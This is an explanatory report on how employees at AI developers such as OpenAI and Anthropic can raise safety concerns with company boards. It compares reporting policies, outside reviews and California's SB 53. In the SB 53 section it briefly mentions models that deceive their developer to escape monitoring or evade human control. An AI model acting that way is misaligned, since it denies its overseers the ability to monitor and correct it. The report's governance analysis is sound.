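# Board-level channels for employee safety concerns at AI developers

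## What a board-level channel is and why employees asked for one

A board-level channel lets an employee raise a concern with one or more of a company's directors without a manager being able to stop it. Listed companies in the United States must have one for complaints about accounting. Both the channel and its subject are newer at companies that develop advanced AI. Employees there usually raise a safety concern, which is a good-faith belief that a model, or the way the company tests and releases it, could cause serious harm, whether or not anybody broke a rule.

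On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter asked AI companies for, among other things, an anonymous way to raise safety concerns with their boards.

### Boards, directors and committees

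Anthropic's governance page, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes the standard arrangement: a board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. Directors typically meet only a few times a year, read papers that management prepares, and vote on a few large matters, including whether the chief executive keeps the job. A researcher who thinks the chief executive is about to do something dangerous therefore has reason to reach the board, because nobody else inside the company can overrule the chief executive.

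Some directors are executives. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to management. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed seven independent directors and one executive, chief executive Sam Altman, on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The difference matters to an employee with a concern because an executive director may have made the decision in question, or may be the boss of the person who objects to it. Independent directors have less to defend, but they also know much less about what happens inside the company.

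A board committee is a small group of directors that handles a particular subject for the full board. Most large companies have an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors. Robin Vince, the chief executive of BNY Mellon, will chair OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. A committee can work well as a channel for employee concerns because it is small and its members come to know the subject, but its membership matters. When OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. An employee who wrote to that committee would have been writing to Altman too, though he could not have kept the report from the other three directors. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security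 practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that Altman had left it.

### The management filter

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer re-examines a test of whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. She concludes that her colleagues gave the model too little time and too few tools, so the reassuring score means very little. She writes to her manager that the company should not release the model based on that score. The manager, who has a launch in two weeks, tells the vice-president that the team has found some limits in the biology test and would like to do more work. The vice-president writes on a slide for the board, "Biology testing complete, follow-up planned."

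Two people each summarised in an ordinary way, and neither lied, but the directors now see a finished test where the researcher saw a reason to stop. Nothing on the slide would prompt the directors to ask about it.

The management filter is any point at which an executive, or staff who answer to one, can stop, delay or reword a concern before directors see it. Rewording weakened the researcher's warning at two such points. Delay would also have made it less useful, because a warning that reaches the board a month after the launch is too late to affect the decision to launch.

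Companies have good reasons to have managers decide which concerns reach the board. A developer with thousands of employees produces far more technical disagreement than a dozen part-time directors could read, and competent managers settle most of it correctly. This arrangement fails when a manager has a stake in the answer or shares a blind spot with the executive above. A board-level channel exists for those cases, but from outside they look like any other disagreement.

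### Four arrangements that people call board-level

The simplest arrangement is an address or telephone number that only a named director answers. Concerns reach the director unfiltered, as long as no company lawyer or assistant opens the mail first. But a director who receives four pages on evaluation methods has to ask somebody whether they are right, and the obvious people to ask work for the executive whose decision is in dispute.

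A hotline is a telephone or web system, often run by an outside vendor, that takes named or anonymous reports. When companies call a hotline board-level, they usually mean that some reports go to a board committee and the rest go to the legal or personnel department. If the vendor sends every report of a certain kind, such as those that name a senior executive, straight to the committee's chair, company staff can't screen those reports first. But if the company's compliance staff read everything first and decide what deserves the committee's time, they can still keep reports from the committee, even though an outside vendor runs the hotline.

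Another option is the periodic report, in which staff tell the board each quarter or year how many cases came in, of what kind, and how they ended. This leaves the filter fully in place, because management's staff choose the categories and write the summaries. The researcher's warning about the pathogen test might appear as one of fourteen "product" cases, marked closed. Directors can still spot patterns in the numbers, such as a sudden drop in reports or a single team that produces half of them, but they will not learn about the test.

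The last arrangement is an ombudsman, who hears concerns in confidence from outside the chain of command. Some ombudsmen have the right to go to directors whenever they choose. That right removes the filter only if the board appoints the ombudsman, sets their pay and is the only body that can dismiss them. An ombudsman whom the chief executive can dismiss still answers to an executive, regardless of the job description. Even when the board has that control, the ombudsman still decides what directors will hear, but has no stake in the launch and may help the employee by explaining a technical worry to directors who are not specialists.

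### Who governs OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies for employees who want to raise concerns. Both companies have unusual structures, so "the board" means something slightly different at each.

OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, which became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, in an October 2025 restructuring. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose as well as returns to stockholders. The Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Under OpenAI's plan, most directors sit on both boards. Bret Taylor, an independent director, chairs both. In September 2026, the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board.

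The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety practices across the whole organisation. Kolter, its chair, votes on the Foundation's board but only observes the Group's, and Christiano joined the committee on the same terms, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. This keeps both men at some distance from the commercial board, but they may still have power. According to Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that follows the restructuring, the Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. The coalition also highlights a promise that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained, which requires directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. It is one of 20 concessions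 the coalition counts (Not For Private Gain, 2026). On paper, then, these directors are not allowed to weigh lost revenue against a safety concern that reaches them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar name, but it is an internal group that advises the company's leadership on model risks, so a concern that stops there has not gone beyond management. The Mission Advisory Council's position is less clear. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, is addressed to the Council, the committee and the advisory group as bodies that "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI had just dismissed the three, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. The letter does not name the Council's members or describe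 its powers, so an employee could not tell from it whether a message to the Council would reach a director.

Most of Anthropic's board is chosen by a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who had served as Anthropic's outside counsel, explained that the Trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the directors over time. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist, chairs the Trust. In January 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026).

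Trustees are not directors, however. The Trust acts by electing and removing board members. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. An employee who wrote to a trustee would bypass management but would not reach the board. The trustee could press the directors the Trust elected and, as a last resort, help replace them, but this would be a slow remedy if the concern were about a launch two weeks away.

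On Anthropic's board itself, the natural recipients would be the safety and risk committee, which consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, or the lead independent director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* took these names from Anthropic's filing of October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* identifies Daniela Amodei as both company president and board chair. She is also the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and sits on the committee that nominates directors. A policy that told employees to write to the board chair would therefore send them to an independent director at OpenAI but to an executive at Anthropic.

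### What the signatories asked for

The *Right to Warn* letter appeared one week after OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee, which still included Altman. Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had all left. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. All four signatories then employed at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which suggests they did not feel safe signing by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

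Hilton and colleagues argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and the quality of their safeguards that outsiders do not. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, the group argued, but broad confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault. Lawrence Lessig, the group's unpaid lawyer, called employees "an important line of safety defense," according to TIME.

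The letter put four principles to the companies:

- They would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, nor punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits. (OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with departing staff had come to light the month before.)
- They would provide an anonymous process for raising concerns.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could also speak to the public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
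- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

For the second principle, the signatories wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" through which both current and former staff could take their concerns about risk to three recipients: the board, regulators and a suitable outside body that understands the subject.

A process is verifiably anonymous if employees can check that nobody is able to trace their reports. A company's promise not to trace them falls short of this because the company could break it. The signatories did not explain how to build such a process. Software can hide an employee's name, but it can do little about identifying details in the report itself. If only six people knew the result of a test, a report about that result narrows the possible sources to those six.

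The signatories wanted reports to reach a regulator and an outside body as well as the board. They wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight, which suggests why they did not want to rely on directors alone. A board that ignored a report would know that others had read it. A company that opens a channel only to its directors has met part of the request, and arguably the weaker part.

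In return, the signatories accepted that once an adequate process existed, employees should use it before going public, but they claimed the freedom to go public until then. This gives a company a selfish reason to build the channel. However, the signatories did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice, it will often be an employee who has confidential documents.

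### Concerns that involve no breach

Large companies already had systems for reporting misconduct, meaning breaches of law or company policy. Hilton and colleagues thought ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because "they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Their argument was about legal protections, but the same problem affects companies' internal reporting systems.

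In the pathogen example, the researcher's colleagues followed the company's procedure. Suppose also that no statute fixed how long they had to test the model, that the executive who approved the launch had the authority to do so, and that no harm has yet occurred. An investigator would usually ask whether somebody broke a law or a policy, correctly answer no, and close the case. That wouldn't tell the directors what they needed to know, which is whether the test result was strong enough to justify the company's reliance on it.

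The two kinds of case also call for different people and different speeds. A fraud case usually depends on documents and dates, which a lawyer can collect over some months. The researcher's concern depends on what a model could do with better tools, a question on which specialists may honestly disagree, and it is much less useful once the model has launched. She is also more at risk of dismissal, because even where the law protects people who report illegal acts, a manager can call someone who reported only a risk obstructive and dismiss her for that. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, partly addresses this gap. Company policies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's earlier policy opened with a duty to report misconduct (OpenAI, 2024), and the company describes the revised version as also protecting the right to raise AI safety issues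 (OpenAI, 2026).

There is a serious case against accepting warnings of serious harm as well as reports of broken rules. Doing so could let in many more reports at a company where many of the staff believe the technology as a whole could cause serious harm, and a director might receive a report from every employee who lost an argument over test methods. Requiring good faith and serious harm would exclude complaints about pay but not warnings from sincere specialists who are wrong, so a director who wants the correct warnings will have to read some mistaken ones too.

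## What AI developers' published policies promise

Two AI developers have published policies that would tell the researcher in the pathogen example where to go after her manager rewords her warning. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and Anthropic published its own in December 2025, and both have since changed what they promise. Whether either company gives her a board-level channel depends on who receives her report, who can stop it, what directors learn and how soon, what happens if the report concerns a senior executive, and whether she can appeal.

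### OpenAI's policy of October 2024

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) separated alleged misconduct from disagreement with the company's decisions. Investigators handled reports of misconduct, which included breaches of law or company policy on AI safety. Concerns about a decision, such as a product launch, went to the team responsible for that subject.

The researcher doesn't allege a breach, so her report would have gone back to the people preparing the launch. She could have filed it anonymously through OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, but the same people would still have decided what to do about it.

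OpenAI's policy mentioned the board in only one sentence, which said the company had a process for escalating "certain categories of concerns directly to the Audit Committee". It did not name the categories. The sentence was in the passage on misconduct, so a safety concern that involved no breach had no stated route to a director. OpenAI set no time limits and kept discretion over whether to give feedback. It also asked employees not to conduct their own investigations. That makes sense in a fraud case, where an amateur might alert the suspect, but it fits less well when a researcher's evidence for a safety concern is her own re-examination of a test.

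In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked developers who could receive reports under their policies. OpenAI's answer included a board member or board committee. Its policy listed managers, the personnel department, the legal team and the Integrity Line, but only as examples. The survey answer may therefore have been true, but an employee could not have learned it from the policy.

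### OpenAI's revision of January 2026

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, expands the text to 13 pages and gives AI safety concerns their own category. The category covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's models, products or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include insufficient safeguards and gaps in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A researcher can now report such a concern under the policy without accusing anyone.

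OpenAI prefers that an employee first raise a safety concern in ordinary research and launch discussions because, it says, such questions need a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance runs the Integrity Line, so the same team handles the concern either way, reviewing it with "relevant subject matter experts". The team may conclude that the concern raises a business or policy decision "made with appropriate stakeholder involvement", or it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".

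This is an improvement, because OpenAI now names a committee of directors as a possible destination for a safety concern. But Compliance, which is part of management, screens concerns first. The policy doesn't say when Compliance must write to the committee, and the other two destinations are inside management. Compliance could follow the policy and still send a warning about a launch to the executives who want the launch. The advisory group isn't a way around them either, because OpenAI's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove that power.

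OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It is meant to check whether the right people are making a safety decision with enough information. That question suits the researcher's case fairly well, since her complaint is that directors saw "Biology testing complete" on a slide. Under the policy, a conscientious compliance officer could compare the slide with her original message and report the difference upwards, but a less curious one could close the matter after confirming that every department had signed off.

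Much also depends on which experts the investigators consult. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said its investigators could hire outside experts without approval, but when asked how they obtained technical expertise, it selected only consultation with internal AI specialists. OpenAI does not rule out consulting members of the team whose test is in dispute.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, and it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.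 For safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to follow up and to tell the employee when the review is over. The passage on these concerns contains no deadline and no check for conflicts of interest. A concern raised two weeks before a launch could therefore still be under review when the launch goes ahead.

OpenAI has separate procedures for safety concerns and misconduct. Its examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies count as misconduct. An employee who wants the investigator and 30-day update that come with a misconduct report therefore has a reason to claim that a colleague broke the rules on purpose, even if carelessness is more likely.

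OpenAI also weakened its commitment to involve the board in misconduct cases. Under the 2024 policy, some categories of cases went straight to the Audit Committee. The 2026 policy says only that OpenAI "may also notify" the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. OpenAI used similar language when it announced the revision. Its practice may not have changed, but employees can no longer rely on the policy to send those cases to the committee.

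Neither procedure has a separate route for a report about a senior executive. The conflict check should keep an accused executive from running the investigation. But the investigator still reports the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, and it is unclear who that is when the report is about the chief executive. OpenAI describes no appeal and warns that employees may not be completely satisfied, because people can disagree about AI safety in good faith.

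In 2024, OpenAI forbade its staff to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 policy omits that ban and states that OpenAI has no access to metadata that would identify the reporter. The old ban addressed the more realistic threat, because if six people knew about the pathogen test, a manager could make a good guess without metadata. The new definition of retaliation does include subtle treatment such as deliberately isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how a retaliating manager would probably describe a bad review.

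The clearest way for OpenAI employees to bypass management is to report to an outside authority. They may do so without telling OpenAI first, and the policy directs them to the California attorney general's hotline for concerns that include potentially catastrophic safety issues. They still have to be careful with evidence, because OpenAI counts mishandling restricted data as misconduct. OpenAI made a similar accusation against the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026, and they dispute it.

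### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. The May 2025 version committed Anthropic to a process through which staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, of possible noncompliance.

Anthropic did not publish how this worked until December 2025, when it released its *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy*. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside vendor's system. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, and reports about that officer went to the company's president. The board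 was to receive periodic updates.

The president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the board. A complaint about the RSO would therefore have reached a director, but that director is also an executive and the chief executive's sister.

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 as version 3.0, and version 3.4 followed on July 8. Under version 3.4, staff can choose who receives their reports of potential noncompliance, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to document each report and its findings. It also promises to update the board every quarter on these reports, "whether substantiated or not", and to notify the board promptly if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. When a report concerns the RSO's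 conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member.

The most valuable part of this commitment is that the quarterly updates include unsubstantiated reports. An executive who wrongly dismisses a concern cannot keep directors from learning that somebody raised it, and a director who sees three dismissed reports about the same team can ask for the files. However, Anthropic does not specify how much detail the updates contain, and the people who write them may reword a concern as easily as the vice-president did on the slide. Directors hear quickly only about cases that management has already confirmed. News of the others can take three months, which will usually be too late for a launch two weeks away.

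The RSO and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The RSO also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An employee who reports that Anthropic approved a release on weak evidence is therefore questioning a decision the RSO helped make, and by default the RSO would judge whether it broke the policy. She could argue that her report concerns the RSO's conduct, which would bring in a board member, but the RSP does not specify who decides whether she is right.

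The RSP's new wording also does not require the board member to be independent. Because Amodei is both president and a director, the company could satisfy it by keeping the December arrangement. The RSP has no special rule for reports about the chief executive, even though the alternative recipient may well answer to the chief executive. Like OpenAI's policy, it provides no appeal process.

The channel's main limit is that it only takes reports of RSP breaches, and the researcher's colleagues followed the company's procedure. Her best argument would be that Anthropic promises in the RSP to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, and that a short test with poor tools doesn't meet that promise. But "significant effort" is a vague standard for an accusation of noncompliance. A channel for breaches also covers less whenever a company relaxes the underlying policy, because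 employees can't report a breach of a commitment that no longer exists. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating in version 3.0 of the RSP from earlier commitments to pause.

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which it says is how it complies with SB 53 and which covers offensive cyber capabilities, among other risks. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. An inadequate cyber test might therefore breach the compliance framework without breaching the RSP, and it isn't clear that the anonymous RSP channel would accept a report about it.

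AIWI noted that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which were not public in December 2025. The company's transparency page, updated in July 2026, gives only an outline of them. Besides the RSP channel, Anthropic lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum seems the natural place for the researcher's concern, but Anthropic mentions no connection between it and the board. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its then unpublished whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns even if nobody had violated a specific policy, which would include hers. It is not public who would receive her concern or whether a director would hear of it.

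She has one other way to reach directors, though Anthropic does not present it as a reporting channel. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the reasons for going ahead. It asks staff for feedback on each report, particularly on weaknesses in method, which is the subject of her criticism. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the RSO must send this feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the report. But they send it after they have approved the report, and Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with every release, so her objection might reach directors intact but some time after the launch.

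The table follows a safety concern that involves no breach at OpenAI and a report of an RSP breach at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, RSP version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, personnel, legal staff or the Integrity Line, who refer it to the responsible team | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | The RSO or another executive who does not report to the RSO |
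| Who can stop it | The responsible team | Compliance, or the executives to whom Compliance sends it | The executives who handle it, though the board still gets a quarterly update |
| What the board learns, and when | No stated route | Whatever Compliance sends to the Safety and Security Committee, with no deadline | Reports of potential noncompliance every quarter; substantiated material risks promptly |
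| If it concerns a senior executive | No separate route | No separate route | A board member among the recipients if it concerns the RSO; no rule for the chief executive |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated | None stated |

### What other developers have made public

Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public whistleblowing policy and pointed to its code of conduct, but the institute concluded in its summary of company disclosures that Google DeepMind had no such policy. The internal rules Google described in the institute's survey are, as described, stronger than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published. A board member or committee can receive reports. The company acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may escalate internally and to regulators. If employees could hold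 Google to these terms, they would have something close to an appeal, at least against delay. However, the evidence for these rules consists of Google's own checkbox answers in the survey.

xAI's answers describe a much narrower system. Its policy, also unpublished, covers violations of law and no other safety concerns. Reports go to a manager, the legal or personnel department, or a government authority, and xAI did not select a board member as a recipient. It has no time limits. The researcher's warning about the pathogen test would fall outside the policy altogether.

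Meta's code of conduct mentions a *Whistleblower and Complaint Policy*, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy. The code describes reporting channels and how investigations work, though, and Meta's hotline is public. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published no policy or only fragments by December 2025. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba tells employees in its code of ethics to report to a compliance officer, while DeepSeek and Z.ai had no public policy. Neither organisation rated Microsoft.

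AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025 to persuade the holdouts. The campaign began with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said one AI company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. He declined to name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

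AIWI argues on its campaign page, *AI Companies*, that such policies contain no trade secrets and that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. The procedures themselves do seem to contain no trade secrets. A company might worry more that employees and journalists would hold it to a written deadline, but the purpose of publishing a deadline is to let them do so.

### Outside scores and reviews

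The Future of Life Institute's index includes three indicators on whistleblowing, which cover how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and record. Institute staff collect public documents and send each company a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then grade each company in six domains, and each expert decides how much weight to give an indicator. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and evidence up to June 3. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey.

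Three of the four indicators in the governance and accountability domain concern whistleblowing, so the domain grade roughly reflects how the experts see whistleblowing systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored policy quality alone in July 2025, and a second edition followed in November. In July the institute also scored ISO 37002, the international standard for such systems, at 8.35 as a benchmark.

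| Developer | Policy quality, July 2025 | Policy quality, November 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | C- |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | D+ |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | F |

Google DeepMind's rise from 1.54 to 4.9 in four months probably reflects its survey answers more than any reform. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI, whose policy was public, despite getting only 2 out of 10 for how easily people could find its own. Companies earned points in November for saying they had good rules, so the scores are weak evidence of whether an employee could use those rules. The scores also predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision. They are therefore too rough to rank the top three.

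In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute called Meta's scores for policy quality reasonable but thought the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Transformer had reported that Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. An employee deciding whether to report a concern will probably pay more attention to Meta's treatment of Wynn-Williams than to its policy.

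AIWI examined OpenAI's policies in more detail, comparing the 2024 version with the EU's whistleblowing directive and with best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. The reviewers included an employment lawyer, a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation, and Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group behind ISO 37002. AIWI identified seven priority problems, two of which were the most serious for a board-level channel. OpenAI's legal team, whose job is to protect the company, controlled the reporting system, and AIWI saw no evidence that the board oversaw it.

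In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revised policy wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI praised the central role of Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new time limits, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms beforehand, but OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision, so it is unclear how much AIWI's advice influenced the changes.

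AIWI's credit for the time limits is too generous where safety concerns are involved, because OpenAI set the two-day and 30-day limits in its procedure for misconduct, and the researcher with doubts about a test would not benefit from them. The policy's text supports AIWI's criticisms better. AIWI found no appeal process and no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. It could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal team, the personnel department and executives. It also found no commitment to report to the board on the system's use, and it noted that the policy omits several duties under SB 53.

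AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and helps them find lawyers, so it has reason to look for faults. But anyone can check these findings by reading 13 pages. AIWI also acknowledged that OpenAI might already do some things its policy omits.

### From the text to the practice

An employee can cite a published policy when a manager tells her to drop a concern, but she may not be able to enforce it. AIWI warned that internal policies create no legal rights unless they explicitly provide for them, and that American technology companies can typically dismiss employees at will. OpenAI's ban on retaliation may therefore give an employee little protection beyond what statutes already provide.

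Anthropic goes further than OpenAI in letting outsiders check its conduct. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed the RSP's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check whether the quarterly updates reached the board, but not whether Anthropic was right to dismiss a report, because the review does not cover substantive outcomes.

Some obstacles to reporting would never appear in a policy. In interviews with current and former insiders, AIWI found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One former insider said that managers were automatically notified when an employee took part in training on the internal reporting process. At a company where this happens, an employee who took the training before reporting a concern would reveal her intentions to her managers. AIWI's campaign page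 does not give the number of interviews, and one person's account may not be typical.

AIWI asks companies how many reports they received and resolved, how many were anonymous, how many reporters complained of retaliation and how many later left. None of the six developers on its campaign page had published these figures. According to AIWI, Anthropic had informally shared some information about use of its system during a review of the RSP with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has also promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy. By contrast, 54 percent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

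The numbers would need careful interpretation, since a company with few reports may have few problems or staff who are afraid to report them. Directors would learn most from knowing how many safety concerns reached them before the decision in question and how many reached them afterwards.

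## What the law requires of AI developers

Companies can change their own policies at any time, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to run an anonymous channel for certain safety concerns and to share the concerns raised through it with their directors. Neither US federal law nor EU law provides a comparable route to the board for AI safety concerns. SB 53 is therefore the best case for judging how much a statute can help the researcher with doubts about the pathogen test.

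### Who can use California's channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must set up the internal channel.

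The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. That list now looks too short, since it omitted Anthropic, which had published a framework for complying with SB 53. Google DeepMind has to count the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, so only the computing threshold could exempt it.

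Within a large developer, only covered employees have a right to use the channel. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. They also include tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to injury or property damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

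The researcher almost certainly qualifies, because her job is to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A product manager who noticed that the board slide was misleading probably does not. Many employees fall between the two. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover anyone responsible for information security, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks, and that the courts may have to settle the question. Until they do, some employees will have to choose whether to report without knowing if they are covered.

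### What the employee has to believe

A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

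A pathogen fits this definition well, but the researcher's evidence does not, because she has shown only that her colleagues' test was too weak to rule out expert-level help from the model. A compliance officer could object that uncertainty about a danger is not a specific danger. Her best answer is that it is dangerous to release a model whose abilities nobody has measured properly, particularly if earlier models came close to being useful to an attacker. Good faith is a lenient standard, so that argument should be enough to let her use the channel.

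An employee who is concerned about inadequate safety testing may be able to rely on SB 53's transparency rules. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework promises testers enough time and good tools, a rushed test breaks the law. Publishing a reassuring test score without its limitations could be misleading, although SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

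Under California law, some concerns that used to involve no breach are now reports of a breach. However, developers write their own frameworks and now have a reason to keep them vague.

### Anonymity and monthly updates

SB 53 requires the channel to be a "reasonable internal process" but doesn't define "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may not trust a channel run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. Either arrangement might be lawful, since developers don't have to use an outside vendor or have a director receive the reports. Managers can therefore still filter reports as they arrive.

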